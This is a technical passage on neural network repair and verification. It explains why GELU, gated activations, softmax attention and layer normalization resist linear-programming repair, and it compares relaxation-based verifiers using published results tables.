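A condition such as $X=0.5$, which fixes the input to a single number, satisfies all three of APRNN's requirements but is useless in practice. If the LP fixes every GELU's input to its original value, the edited layer can't change the network's answers on the listed inputs. Fixing the inputs to new values would require finding good values first, which is the nonlinear problem the LP was supposed to avoid. If the repair covers a region, the neuron would have to receive the same input at every point in it.

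GELU is almost straight far from zero. From $x=3$ upwards it differs from $x$ by less than 0.0045, so a method could treat it as linear there and allow for the error. But the method would have to push every neuron's input above 3 or below −3, as APRNN must with Hardswish.

### Correct at both ends and wrong in between

Region repair has a second problem even when the weights stay fixed, because GELU can satisfy a bound at both ends of an interval and violate it in between. For example, suppose a single neuron computes GELU$(x)$, and its output must be at least −0.1 for every $x$ from −2 to 0. The output is about −0.046 at $x=-2$ and 0 at $x=0$, so it meets the requirement at both ends, but at $x=-0.75$ it is about −0.17, which is too low.

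With ReLU, PRDNN would cut the interval at the bend and check the ends of each piece. Cutting this interval at −1 happens to reveal the failure, because GELU(−1) is about −0.16. But GELU is still curved between neighboring points after any finite number of cuts, so checking only those points can't prove that the whole interval meets the requirement.

GELU is convex between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, so its curve there lies below the straight line between any two of its points. If a neuron's input stays within that range, checking the output at the smallest and largest inputs is enough to prove that it never exceeds a given upper limit. This argument rarely extends to a whole network, because the next layer usually gives some neurons positive weights and others negative ones, and a negative weight turns a convex curve into a concave one.

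### Enclosing the curve between two lines

Verifiers work with known weights and don't need linear pieces because they use a linear relaxation. If a neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$, they find one line that stays above GELU on that interval and one that stays below it. Where the curve is convex, the chord (the straight line joining the curve's two endpoints) lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Where the curve is concave, the chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it.

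On the interval from −1 to 1, the chord runs from −0.159 to 0.841, and the tangent at 0 has the same slope:

$$0.5x\;\le\;\mathrm{GELU}(x)\;\le\;0.5x+0.341.$$

The vertical gap is 0.341 everywhere. On any interval from $-a$ to $a$, the same construction gives a gap of $a(\Phi(a)-\tfrac12)$. ReLU's gap, measured between parallel lines of slope 0.5, is $a/2$.

| Input interval | Gap for GELU | Gap for ReLU |
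|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.341 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.954 | 1 |
| −3 to 3 | 1.496 | 1.5 |

For narrow intervals around zero, GELU's gap is about one tenth of the width squared, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the gap. This estimate follows from the peak curvature of 0.797 that *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reports. For wide intervals, the gap grows in proportion to the width, as ReLU's does.

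GELU's gap is smaller than ReLU's on every interval in the table, so curvature alone doesn't make a relaxation loose. ReLU's advantage is that it has no gap on any interval that doesn't contain zero in its interior. From 0 to 1, for instance, ReLU is linear, while GELU has a gap of about 0.08.

The gaps add up when a network combines neurons, and the best line for one neuron may be a poor choice for the network. The function $y=\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its maximum on the interval from −1 to 1 is 1. To bound it from above, a verifier needs an upper line for the first GELU and a lower line for the second. Using the chord as the upper line and the tangent at 0 as the lower line gives a bound of 1.34. Replacing that tangent with the horizontal one at GELU's minimum lowers the bound to 1.01, and using the tangent at −1 gives exactly 1. Many tools choose the lines that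 enclose the least area, and on this interval that rule selects the tangent at 0 as the lower line.

### Shifting a line of any slope

Verifiers therefore search for the slopes that give the best bounds on the network's output. They must make sure that each line they try still encloses the curve, which usually takes a hand-made rule for each activation function. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, describe a general method called SLiR. It takes any slope $m$ and shifts the line up just far enough to clear the activation function $f$:

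$$b(m)=\max_{l\le x\le u}\big(f(x)-mx\big),$$

so that $mx+b(m)$ is a valid upper line. Taking the minimum instead gives a lower line. On the interval from −1 to 1, a slope of 0.5 gives $b=0.341$ and reproduces the chord. A slope of 0.6 gives $b=0.441$, a valid line that is no better at $x=-1$ and worse everywhere else. SLiR excludes such wasteful slopes before it searches.

No simple formula locates the maximum for GELU. SLiR first approximates the curve with straight segments, then shifts each segment up or down until it is provably above or below the curve. This produces a piecewise-linear upper bound and a piecewise-linear lower bound, with a thin band of error between them. Finding $b(m)$ then only requires checking the ends of the segments, which is fast enough to repeat while gradient descent adjusts the slopes.

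Kern and colleagues tested local robustness on 100 images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. They compared SLiR with α-CROWN, a leading verifier with its own rule for GELU. The last row shows the number of images for which an attack failed to change the network's answer, so no sound method could certify more.

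| GELU networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, first choice of lines | 64 | 11 |
| α-CROWN, after adjusting the lines | 70 | 14 |
| SLiR, first choice of lines | 72 | 20 |
| SLiR, after adjusting the lines | 75 | 21 |
| Upper limit from the attack | 92 | 60 |

SLiR's initial lines beat α-CROWN's adjusted ones. But the gain for GELU is far smaller than the paper's headline figure of up to 7.8 times as many verified properties. That figure matches the result for another activation function, LiSHT, or $x\tanh(x)$, for which SLiR certified 86 digits and the best competing method certified 11. Even with SLiR's lines, 17 digits and 39 photographs remained undecided. Either the bounds were still too loose for these images, or the attack missed a way to fool the network.

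### Splitting the interval

Splitting a neuron's input interval and proving the property separately for each part also tightens the bounds. Splitting the interval from −1 to 1 at zero reduces GELU's gap from 0.341 to about 0.08 on each half. The same split would make a ReLU exactly linear on each half, whereas a GELU needs more splits to reduce the gap further.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, built this idea into a tool called GenBaB. It estimates which neuron's split would most improve the final bound, and looks up a good splitting point in a precomputed table. They tested it on four-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255. For each network, they left out images that a simpler method had already verified and images on which an attack could fool the network,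 and kept 100 of the rest.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Verified without splitting | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 82 |
| 200 | 33 | 65 |
| 500 | 27 | 39 |

On a larger GELU network with residual connections, splitting raised the number of verified images from 24 to 74. Splitting helped much less when the input region was larger. For the network with 100 neurons per layer, GenBaB raised the count from 39 to 65 when pixels could change by 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 when they could change by 8/255. A larger region gives wider intervals at the neurons, which probably need more splits than the five-minute time limit allowed.

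SLiR and GenBaB verify networks with fixed weights, so they can compute each neuron's input interval before choosing the lines. In a repair, the interval also depends on the unknown weights. Parametric linear relaxation, discussed below, derives bounds for that case. Replacing GELU with ReLU avoids the problem.

### Why gated activations are harder

SwiGLU multiplies $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ by $b$, and both factors depend on the layer's input. SiLU alone is not a great obstacle, because it has a single input and a shape much like GELU's. SLiR certified 76 of the 100 digits for a network that used SiLU (also called Swish). The product is harder to enclose because its graph is a saddle. It bends upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so a tangent plane cuts through it however small the region.

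Write $s$ for $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$, and suppose that $s$ lies between $s_l$ and $s_u$, and $b$ between $b_l$ and $b_u$. The products $(s-s_l)(b-b_l)$ and $(s-s_l)(b_u-b)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying them out gives the kind of bounds that Shi and colleagues use for multiplication:

$$b_l s+s_l b-s_l b_l\;\le\;sb\;\le\;b_u s+s_l b-s_l b_u.$$

The gap between these planes at the center of the rectangle is half the product of the two widths, and no other pair of planes has a smaller gap there. If $a$ and $b$ both range from −1 to 1, then $s$ ranges from −0.27 to 0.73 and the gap is 1, about three times GELU's gap on the same interval. If they range from −3 to 3, the gap is about 9.4, compared with 1.5 for GELU. Relaxing SiLU adds more error.

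Splitting also takes more memory for a function of two inputs, because there are two intervals to divide. GenBaB's table of splitting points takes 4 megabytes for a function of one input and 800 megabytes for multiplication, even though the table for multiplication uses steps ten times as large.

The gate does have one advantage for pointwise repair. If only the weights that produce $b$ may change, $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ is a known number for each listed input, and the layer's output is exactly linear in the unknown weights. In a GELU layer, this is true only of the second matrix. If the weights behind both $a$ and $b$ may change, the output contains products of unknowns and the nonlinear SiLU, so the exact problem is no longer an LP.

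## Softmax attention multiplies and exponentiates its inputs

GELU bends one number at a time. Attention multiplies numbers by one another, and both factors can depend on the input. For a single head, the output at position $i$ is

$$o_i=W_O\sum_j\alpha_{ij}W_Vx_j,$$

where softmax computes the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ from the scores $s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)/\sqrt{d_k}$. The matrix $W_O$, called the output matrix, turns the head's result back into a vector of full length so that the model can add the heads together.

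### Four nonlinear steps

A very small head contains every difficulty. Suppose there are two positions, each holding a single number, so that the four matrices are single numbers too. Write $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. With two positions, softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, and the output at position 1 is

$$o_1=w_Ow_V\big[x_1+(x_2-x_1)\,\sigma\big(w_Qw_K\,x_1(x_2-x_1)\big)\big].$$

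When $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$, $w_Q=1.1$ and the other three weights equal 1, the scores differ by 1.1, the attention weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is about 1.75.

The query–key product is bilinear in $w_Q$ and $w_K$ and quadratic in the input, so doubling both inputs quadruples the difference between the scores, from 1.1 to 4.4. The exponential turns differences between scores into ratios, so adding 1 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 2.72. Dividing by the sum makes every attention weight depend on every score, so raising one score lowers all the other weights. The head then multiplies the attention weights by the values, both of which vary with the input. Doubling the inputs raises the output from 1.75 to 3.98, whereas a linear function would give 3.5.

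*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls the products and the division "cross-nonlinearity" because each combines two varying quantities. An ordinary feed-forward network with fixed weights has no such operation.

### One matrix at a time

In a pointwise repair, the input is fixed and the prefix is frozen, so the vectors $x_j$ are known. The choice of unknown matrices then determines whether an LP can express the head's output.

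| Unknown | Scores | Attention weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_V$ only | Known | Known | Linear |
| $W_O$ only | Known | Known | Linear |
| $W_V$ and $W_O$ | Known | Known | Bilinear |
| $W_Q$ only | Linear | Nonlinear | Nonlinear |
| $W_K$ only | Linear | Nonlinear | Nonlinear |
| $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | Bilinear | Nonlinear | Nonlinear |

With the queries and keys frozen, the attention weights are constants in the LP, and the output is $W_OW_V$ times a known vector, $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_j$. Raising $w_V$ from 1 to about 1.09 is enough to change the small head's output from 1.75 to 1.9.

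Solving for $W_V$ and $W_O$ together produces products of unknowns. The output is linear in the product $M=W_OW_V$, but a repaired $M$ must split back into two matrices of the original sizes. This limits its rank, and linear inequalities cannot express a limit on rank. In the version of BERT that Castin, Ablin and Peyré studied in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the vectors have 768 entries and each head uses queries, keys and values with 64, so $M$ would be a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64.

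The query matrix, by contrast, has a bounded effect on the output. Doubling $w_Q$ from 1.1 to 2.2 raises the small head's output from 1.75 to 1.9. Doubling it again gives 1.99, and no value of $w_Q$ takes the output past 2. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) explains that attention returns a weighted average, so its result always lies among the vectors it averages. Editing queries or keys can therefore move the result only between the existing values.

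A requirement on a nonlinear output can still be a linear constraint on the edited weights. In the small head, "at least 1.9" means the same as "$w_Q$ at least 2.2", which an LP can handle. With a third position, the requirement may not be linear. Suppose the edited query is $(a,b)$, the keys make the three scores 0, $a$ and $b$, the values are 0, 1 and 1, and the output must be at least 0.9. The query $(3,-3)$ gives an output of about 0.95, because the second position gets nearly all the attention weight, and $(-3,3)$ gives the same output through the third position. Their average, $(0,0)$, spreads the attention weight evenly and gives only 0.67. Any average of two solutions of an LP is also a solution, so no LP has exactly the acceptable queries as its solutions.

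A stricter condition can still be linear. Requiring $a\ge2.2$ guarantees an output of at least 0.9 for any $b$, but it excludes every repair that relies on the third position. Choosing in advance which position to rely on makes the LP possible, and APRNN makes the same kind of trade-off when it fixes an activation pattern.

The linear rows of the table apply only to the head's output. If more blocks follow, the edited output feeds into their normalization, GELUs, queries and keys, so the network's final scores are no longer linear in $W_V$ or $W_O$.

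### From one input to a region

For a region of inputs, the attention weights stop being constants even when the query and key matrices are frozen. Keep the weights of the small head, fix $x_1=1$ and let $x_2$ range from −3 to 1. The output is

$$o_1=w_V\big[1+(x_2-1)\,\sigma(1.1(x_2-1))\big],$$

whose graph is a shifted and rescaled copy of SiLU. Suppose it must be at least 0.9. With $w_V=1$, the output is 0.95 at one end of the interval and 1 at the other, so an LP that checked only the endpoints would change nothing. Near $x_2=-0.16$, however, the output falls to 0.75.

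For any one value of $x_2$, the requirement is still a linear inequality in $w_V$, and the strictest of these inequalities comes from a point inside the interval. A search along a line easily finds this point and shows that $w_V$ must rise to about 1.21. But with many positions and hundreds of entries per vector, finding the input that gives the strictest inequality is a hard optimization problem. As with GELU, cutting the region into pieces doesn't help.

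Region repair therefore needs bounds on the head's output that hold for every input at once.

### Planes around a product

The two planes that enclosed SwiGLU's product belong to a set of four, known as McCormick planes. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then

$$xy\ge l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y,\qquad xy\ge u_yx+u_xy-u_xu_y,$$

$$xy\le u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y,\qquad xy\le l_yx+u_xy-u_xl_y.$$

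All four planes come from the same derivation as the SwiGLU bounds. If a query entry is between 0 and 2 and a key entry is between 1 and 3, their product can be anything from 0 to 6. At the center of this rectangle, where the entries are 1 and 2 and their product is 2, the planes narrow the range to between 1 and 3.

An LP can impose all four planes together, and no other set of linear inequalities encloses a single product more tightly. A verifier that passes on only one lower and one upper plane has to choose one from each row. Shi and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that the first plane in each row leaves the least volume between itself and the surface, and that the second leaves the same volume. Their proof relies on the difference between $xy$ and a plane always being smallest at a corner of the rectangle, so they only have to check four points. For a quotient $x/y$, they give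 an example in which the smallest difference occurs inside the rectangle, so they bound $1/y$ first and then bound its product with $x$.

A score sums many such products, so their gaps add up. Suppose a head's queries and keys have 64 entries each, and each entry can vary within an interval of width $w$. At the center of these intervals, the planes for each product are $w^2/2$ apart. Adding the 64 gaps and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ gives an uncertainty of $4w^2$ in the score. For a width of 0.1, this is a harmless 0.04. For a width of 1, it is 4, which the exponential in softmax turns into a factor of about 55.

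The planes also treat the two factors as independent, although the model computes queries and keys from the same vectors. When a position attends to itself and the query and key matrices both equal 1, the score is $x^2$, which is never negative. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the planes allow a score of −1 at $x=0$.

### Weights that no longer sum to one

Softmax has simple bounds of its own. An attention weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. If each score $s_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then

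$$\frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j}+\sum_{k\ne j}e^{u_k}}\;\le\;\alpha_j\;\le\;\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j}+\sum_{k\ne j}e^{l_k}}.$$

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) obtains these bounds by dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_j}$, so that only differences between scores remain. With two scores that each lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the resulting formula puts each weight between 0.269 and 0.731, and both limits are attainable. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range from 0.184 to 1.359, which includes impossible weights above 1. The range is wider because the same score can take one value in the numerator and another in the denominator.

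The better bounds are exact for each weight on its own, but they lose information about the two weights together. Suppose both values equal 10. The head returns a weighted average of 10 and 10, so its output is exactly 10 whatever the scores are. Interval arithmetic multiplies each weight's range by 10 and adds the results:

$$2\times0.269\times10\approx5.4,\qquad 2\times0.731\times10\approx14.6.$$

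The output could reach 5.4 only if both weights were 0.269 at once, but then they would sum to 0.54 instead of 1. Requiring the output to stay above 9 would therefore trigger an unnecessary repair.

Longer sequences make this worse. With 100 positions, the same range of scores and every value equal to 10, the intervals allow outputs from 3.7 to 26.7. The error also depends on how large the values are, when it should depend only on how much they differ. If the two values are 10 and 12, the true output lies between 10.5 and 11.5, but the intervals give 5.9 to 16.1. Writing the output as $10+2\alpha_2$, which is valid because the weights sum to 1, recovers the true range.

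The missing constraint, $\sum_j\alpha_j=1$, is a linear equation, so an LP that has the attention weights as variables can include it. It is harder to include in verifiers that bound each neuron by functions of earlier neurons because, as *STR-Cert* (2024) explains, the equation is not a linear combination of the earlier neurons. *STR-Cert* drops the separate interval for one weight and defines that weight as 1 minus the rest. According to Wei and colleagues, the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues did not enforce the equation, while a 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues did. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves the dependence between the weights by expressing them all in one shared set of symbols, so later steps can still cancel the terms they share.

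### No global limit on sensitivity

One way to certify a network avoids planes and intervals altogether. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than $L$ times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe the certificate that follows. If a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of

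$$\frac{\text{logit gap}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

from the input, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance. The certificate costs one run of the network. A logit gap of 2 and a constant of 10, for example, guarantee the prediction within a distance of 0.14.

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no such constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each position holds one number and the score is $a\,x_ix_j$. If $x_i=0$, all of its scores are 0 and it attends equally to all $N$ positions. The slope of its output with respect to $x_i$ is then

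$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N,$$

where the variance measures how spread out the inputs are. Nothing limits the variance, so nothing limits the slope. Take $a=1$ and inputs 0, −100 and 100. At first the output at the position that holds 0 is 0. Moving that input to 0.01 changes its scores with the other two to −1 and 1, and the output jumps to about 57.5. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't remove the problem.

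The slope of softmax attention is unbounded because attention multiplies queries by keys before the softmax and attention weights by values after it. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the attention weights change at most half as much as the scores do.

The products make attention just as sensitive to its weights. Suppose the first input is 1, the others stay at −100 and 100, and $w_K$, $w_V$ and $w_O$ are all 1. Raising $w_Q$ from 0 to 0.01 then moves the output at the first position from 0.3 to about 58. Repair methods usually limit drawdown indirectly, by keeping the weight change small, so this protection may be weaker when a repair edits query or key weights.

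Kim and colleagues proved that no single Lipschitz constant holds for standard attention over all possible inputs. Attention does have a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs, though they warn that it can be too large to be useful. They also proposed replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance and using one matrix for both queries and keys, which makes attention Lipschitz for inputs of a given length. In a small language-modeling test with a fixed learning rate, the best loss with this attention was 1.008, against 1.017 for the standard kind. Dividing by the proven bound, to make the layer's constant less than 1, raised the best loss to 1.029. The modified attention is still unsuitable for an LP because its squared distances and exponentials are nonlinear.

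Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy a larger model loses under a global bound. They modified the attention and the residual connections, removed layer normalization and limited the weight matrices throughout training. With a bound below 10, a transformer with 145 million parameters reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they loosened the limits enough to match that accuracy, the bound rose to $10^{264}$, which makes the certified distance practically zero.

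That number reflects the bounding method more than the model, because Newhouse and colleagues combined the worst cases for each component, which need not occur together. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the enormous bound was 160, while the unconstrained model reached 148,480. Still, a guarantee has to rest on the bound, not on measured activations. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, the older design for images.

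Local bounds do better because real transformers don't feed arbitrary vectors to attention. Layer normalization limits each vector's length to some radius $R$ that depends only on the normalization's learned parameters. For $n$ vectors of length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues proved that the constant is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n},\qquad A=\frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

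where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With both norms equal to 1 and 100 positions, the bound is about 39 for a radius of 1. For a radius of 15.5, roughly the average length of the vectors entering one of BERT's attention layers, it is about 8,300.

The formula grows with the square root of the sequence length $n$, as did the sensitivity measured on inputs that Castin and colleagues constructed for BERT. On ordinary text, sensitivity grew more slowly, roughly as $n^{1/4}$. In a trained GPT-2, however, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which Castin and colleagues attribute to layer normalization's output vectors, whose size varied with the length of the text. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) tightens the local bound by accounting for how each position spreads its attention.

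## Layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the input

Layer normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter attention, so attention inside a transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant. But it does this by dividing each entry of a vector by a number computed from all the entries, and a linear program cannot express that division when the entries depend on unknown weights.

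### Subtracting the mean is linear

Layer normalization begins by subtracting the mean from each entry. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) writes this step, called centring, as multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$c=Cx,\qquad C=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is a matrix of ones. For example, $C$ turns (5, 1) into (2, −2). Centring is therefore no harder for an LP than any other layer with fixed weights. The last step, which multiplies by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$, is linear too. The difficulty lies between them, in the division by the standard deviation:

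$$z=\frac{c}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}},\qquad v=\frac{\|c\|^2}{d}.$$

If $\varepsilon=0$, doubling $x$ doubles both $c$ and $\sqrt v$, so $z$ stays the same. *SLaNC* (2024) uses this property to rescale the inputs of layer normalization and keep the numbers in the variance calculation within a convenient range. When $\varepsilon=0$, the output $z$ depends only on the direction of $c$, and the squared entries of $z$ always add up to $d$.

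In a pointwise repair, normalizations in the frozen prefix cause no trouble. An LP can also solve for $\gamma$ and $\beta$ if the layers after them are linear and fixed, since $\gamma$ multiplies known numbers. But if the edited layer comes before the normalization, the unknown weights affect both $c$ and $v$, so the network divides one unknown quantity by another.

### What the small constant does

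With two entries, the whole operation depends on half their difference, $u=(x_1-x_2)/2$:

$$z=\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{u^2+\varepsilon}},\ \frac{-u}{\sqrt{u^2+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

When $\varepsilon=0$, normalizing a two-entry vector gives (1, −1) if $x_1$ is larger and (−1, 1) if $x_2$ is larger. When the entries are nearly equal, an arbitrarily small change can flip the output, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Longer vectors have the same problem near points where all their entries are equal.

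The course notes *Transformers* state that layer normalization is Lipschitz continuous exactly when $\varepsilon>0$. The original 2016 definition had $\varepsilon=0$, but every implementation the notes' author knows of uses a positive value. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result for transformers with fixed weights, bounded position information and Lipschitz-continuous operations at each position. Changing one of the $n$ input symbols changes any output of such a transformer by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. Layer normalization with $\varepsilon=0$ is not subject to this limit, and several theoretical constructions use it to amplify small differences.

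A positive $\varepsilon$ limits the slope to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 316 for the common value $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. With this value, the input (0.001, −0.001) normalizes to about (0.30, −0.30). Swapping the two entries changes each entry by 0.002 and each output by about 0.6. In a block with two normalizations, the two limits multiply, giving a worst-case factor of 100,000 from the normalizations alone.

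Most inputs are nowhere near this worst case. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the Jacobian, which for $\gamma=1$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}=\frac1\sigma\left(C-\tfrac1d zz^\top\right),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}.$$

The matrix in brackets removes any change that adds the same number to every entry and shrinks any change that only rescales $c$. It never lengthens a change, so the slope is at most $1/\sigma$. This bound is about 1 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 95 when it is 0.01. A verifier can therefore get a good bound if it can prove $\sigma$ stays well above zero throughout the region.

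### A divisor that seems to reach zero

Interval arithmetic can fail to prove this even when it is obvious. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and $x_2$ between −0.3 and −0.1. Since $x_1$ is always larger, the output with $\varepsilon=0$ is (1, −1) for every input in the region. Interval arithmetic proceeds as follows:

1. The mean lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Subtracting it puts $c_1$ between 0 and 0.4, and $c_2$ between −0.4 and 0.
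3. Each square lies between 0 and 0.16, and so does their average, the variance.
4. The standard deviation lies between 0 and 0.4, so the quotient $c_1/\sqrt v$ has no finite upper bound.

With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the divisor is at least 0.00316, and the upper bound becomes $0.4/0.00316$, or about 126. The true value is just below 1.

The first error occurs in step 2, which treats the mean as independent of $x_1$. Using the matrix $C$ directly gives $c_1=(x_1-x_2)/2$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The documentation of LeanCert's *Transformer Components*, a library of interval calculations with machine-checked proofs, warns of the same error. If an entry and the mean are equal and lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The documentation recommends affine arithmetic, which tracks how quantities depend on one another.

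Even with exact centring, the division still introduces an error. The standard deviation now lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so dividing the intervals gives a range from 0.33 to 3. The range is this wide because the method allows $c_1$ to be large while the standard deviation is small.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't depend on the region at all. The entries of $z$ add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most $d$. If one entry equals $a$, the others add up to $-a$, so their squares add up to at least $a^2/(d-1)$. Hence

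$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{d-1}\le d,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{d-1}.$$

| Method, with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ | Bounds on the first output |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic throughout | 0 to 126 |
| Exact centring, then interval division | 0.33 to 3 |
| The same, with the limit $\sqrt{d-1}$ | 0.33 to 1 |
| True range | 0.9995 to 0.9999 |

The limit prevents errors from earlier layers from growing without bound, since every normalization brings the range back to at most $2\sqrt{d-1}$ times the size of $\gamma$. For vectors with 768 entries, however, it only guarantees that each normalized entry lies between −27.7 and 27.7. The entries' root mean square is about 1, so a range this wide will rarely be enough to prove anything useful.

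Layer normalization is much easier to handle over small regions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues approximate it by its tangent, and the error grows with the square of the region's width divided by $\sigma^3$. They regard this error as negligible and name softmax as the main source of looseness. In their regions, each entry of the word vectors may change by only 0.001 or 0.002, which is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. They keep the standard normalization in GPT-2 small and in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. Beyond the first layer, their results use an error term estimated from 30 sampled inputs with a safety margin, so those results are not strict proofs.

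The error also depends on where the normalization is placed. In the first attention layer of their post-norm model, the query–key scores are exactly quadratic in the input, and their method represents these scores without error. GPT-2 is pre-norm, so it normalizes the input before computing the scores, and the normalization's error carries into them.

### Certified transformers without the division

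Several published certificates for transformers avoid the problem by changing the network. In their 2020 work, Shi and colleagues removed the standard deviation from layer normalization, leaving

$$f(x)=\gamma\odot(x-\bar x)+\beta.$$

This is linear, so it adds no relaxation error. They explain the decision by applying their bounds to the standard formula. To bound the variance from below, their method needs a line that lies under the curve $(x_i-\bar x)^2$ and never goes negative, because the next step takes a square root. If the range of $x_i-\bar x$ includes zero, the only such line is the constant zero. When the region is large, this happens for many entries, so the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes small and the upper bound on the output becomes large.

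Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with each kind of normalization and changed one word vector at a time. The table gives the distance they could certify as a percentage of the distance to the nearest word that changed the model's answer, averaged over ten test sentences. Yelp contains customer reviews, and SST contains sentences labelled by sentiment.

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, altered | Share certified, standard | Share certified, altered |
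|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% | 91.5% | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.016% | 14% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% | 83.2% | 0.082% | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% | 83.5% | 0.017% | 50% |

The certified distances are less informative. For the one-layer Yelp models, the average was 0.019 with the standard normalization and 0.483 without the division, a factor of only 25. But the nearest word that changed the answer was about 15 times farther away in the standard model. This is probably because the standard model normalizes the word vectors immediately, so their overall scale hardly affects its answers and training can leave them much longer.

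Later work kept the altered layer. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removes the division to certify more inputs, citing as precedents Shi and colleagues and *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 paper reported certified distances averaging 28 times those of the previous best method. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) still used normalization without the variance in its standard models, which have up to six layers.

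Comparisons between verifiers on altered networks are fair, but they don't show how well the same verifiers would handle a standard transformer. The certificates are valid only for the altered network, and deleting the divisions from an existing model to make them apply would change the model's answers. The small loss of accuracy is encouraging for training new classifiers, though the table's evidence comes from models with one or two layers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) considers replacing layer normalization with a piecewise-linear operation, or removing it after further training.

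### A linear head directly after the normalization

For a finite list of inputs, one useful repair still works despite the division. The argument below comes from the formulas above, not from a published repair method, so no experiments support it yet.

Consider a pre-norm classifier in which a single matrix turns the output of the final normalization into scores. The repair changes $W_2$, the second feed-forward matrix of the last block. For each listed input, the block's intermediate result $H$ and the activations $a$ that $W_2$ multiplies are known. The vector that enters the final normalization,

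$$Y=H+W_2a+b_2,$$

is therefore linear in the unknown weights. Let $w$ be the head's row for the correct class minus its row for some other class, and let $b_0$ be the difference between the two biases. The correct class leads the other class by

$$\frac{(\gamma\odot w)\cdot CY}{s(Y)}+w\cdot\beta+b_0,\qquad s(Y)=\sqrt{\frac{\|CY\|^2}{d}+\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose this lead must be at least $m$. Since $s(Y)$ is positive, multiplying both sides by it gives an equivalent requirement without a division:

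$$p\cdot Y+t\,s(Y)\ge0,\qquad p=C(\gamma\odot w),\qquad t=w\cdot\beta+b_0-m.$$

The first term is linear in the new weights. $s(Y)$ is the length of the vector made up of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the entries of $CY/\sqrt d$. Length is convex, so the sign of $t$ determines how hard the constraint is.

If $t=0$, the constraint is linear. If $t$ is negative, it becomes

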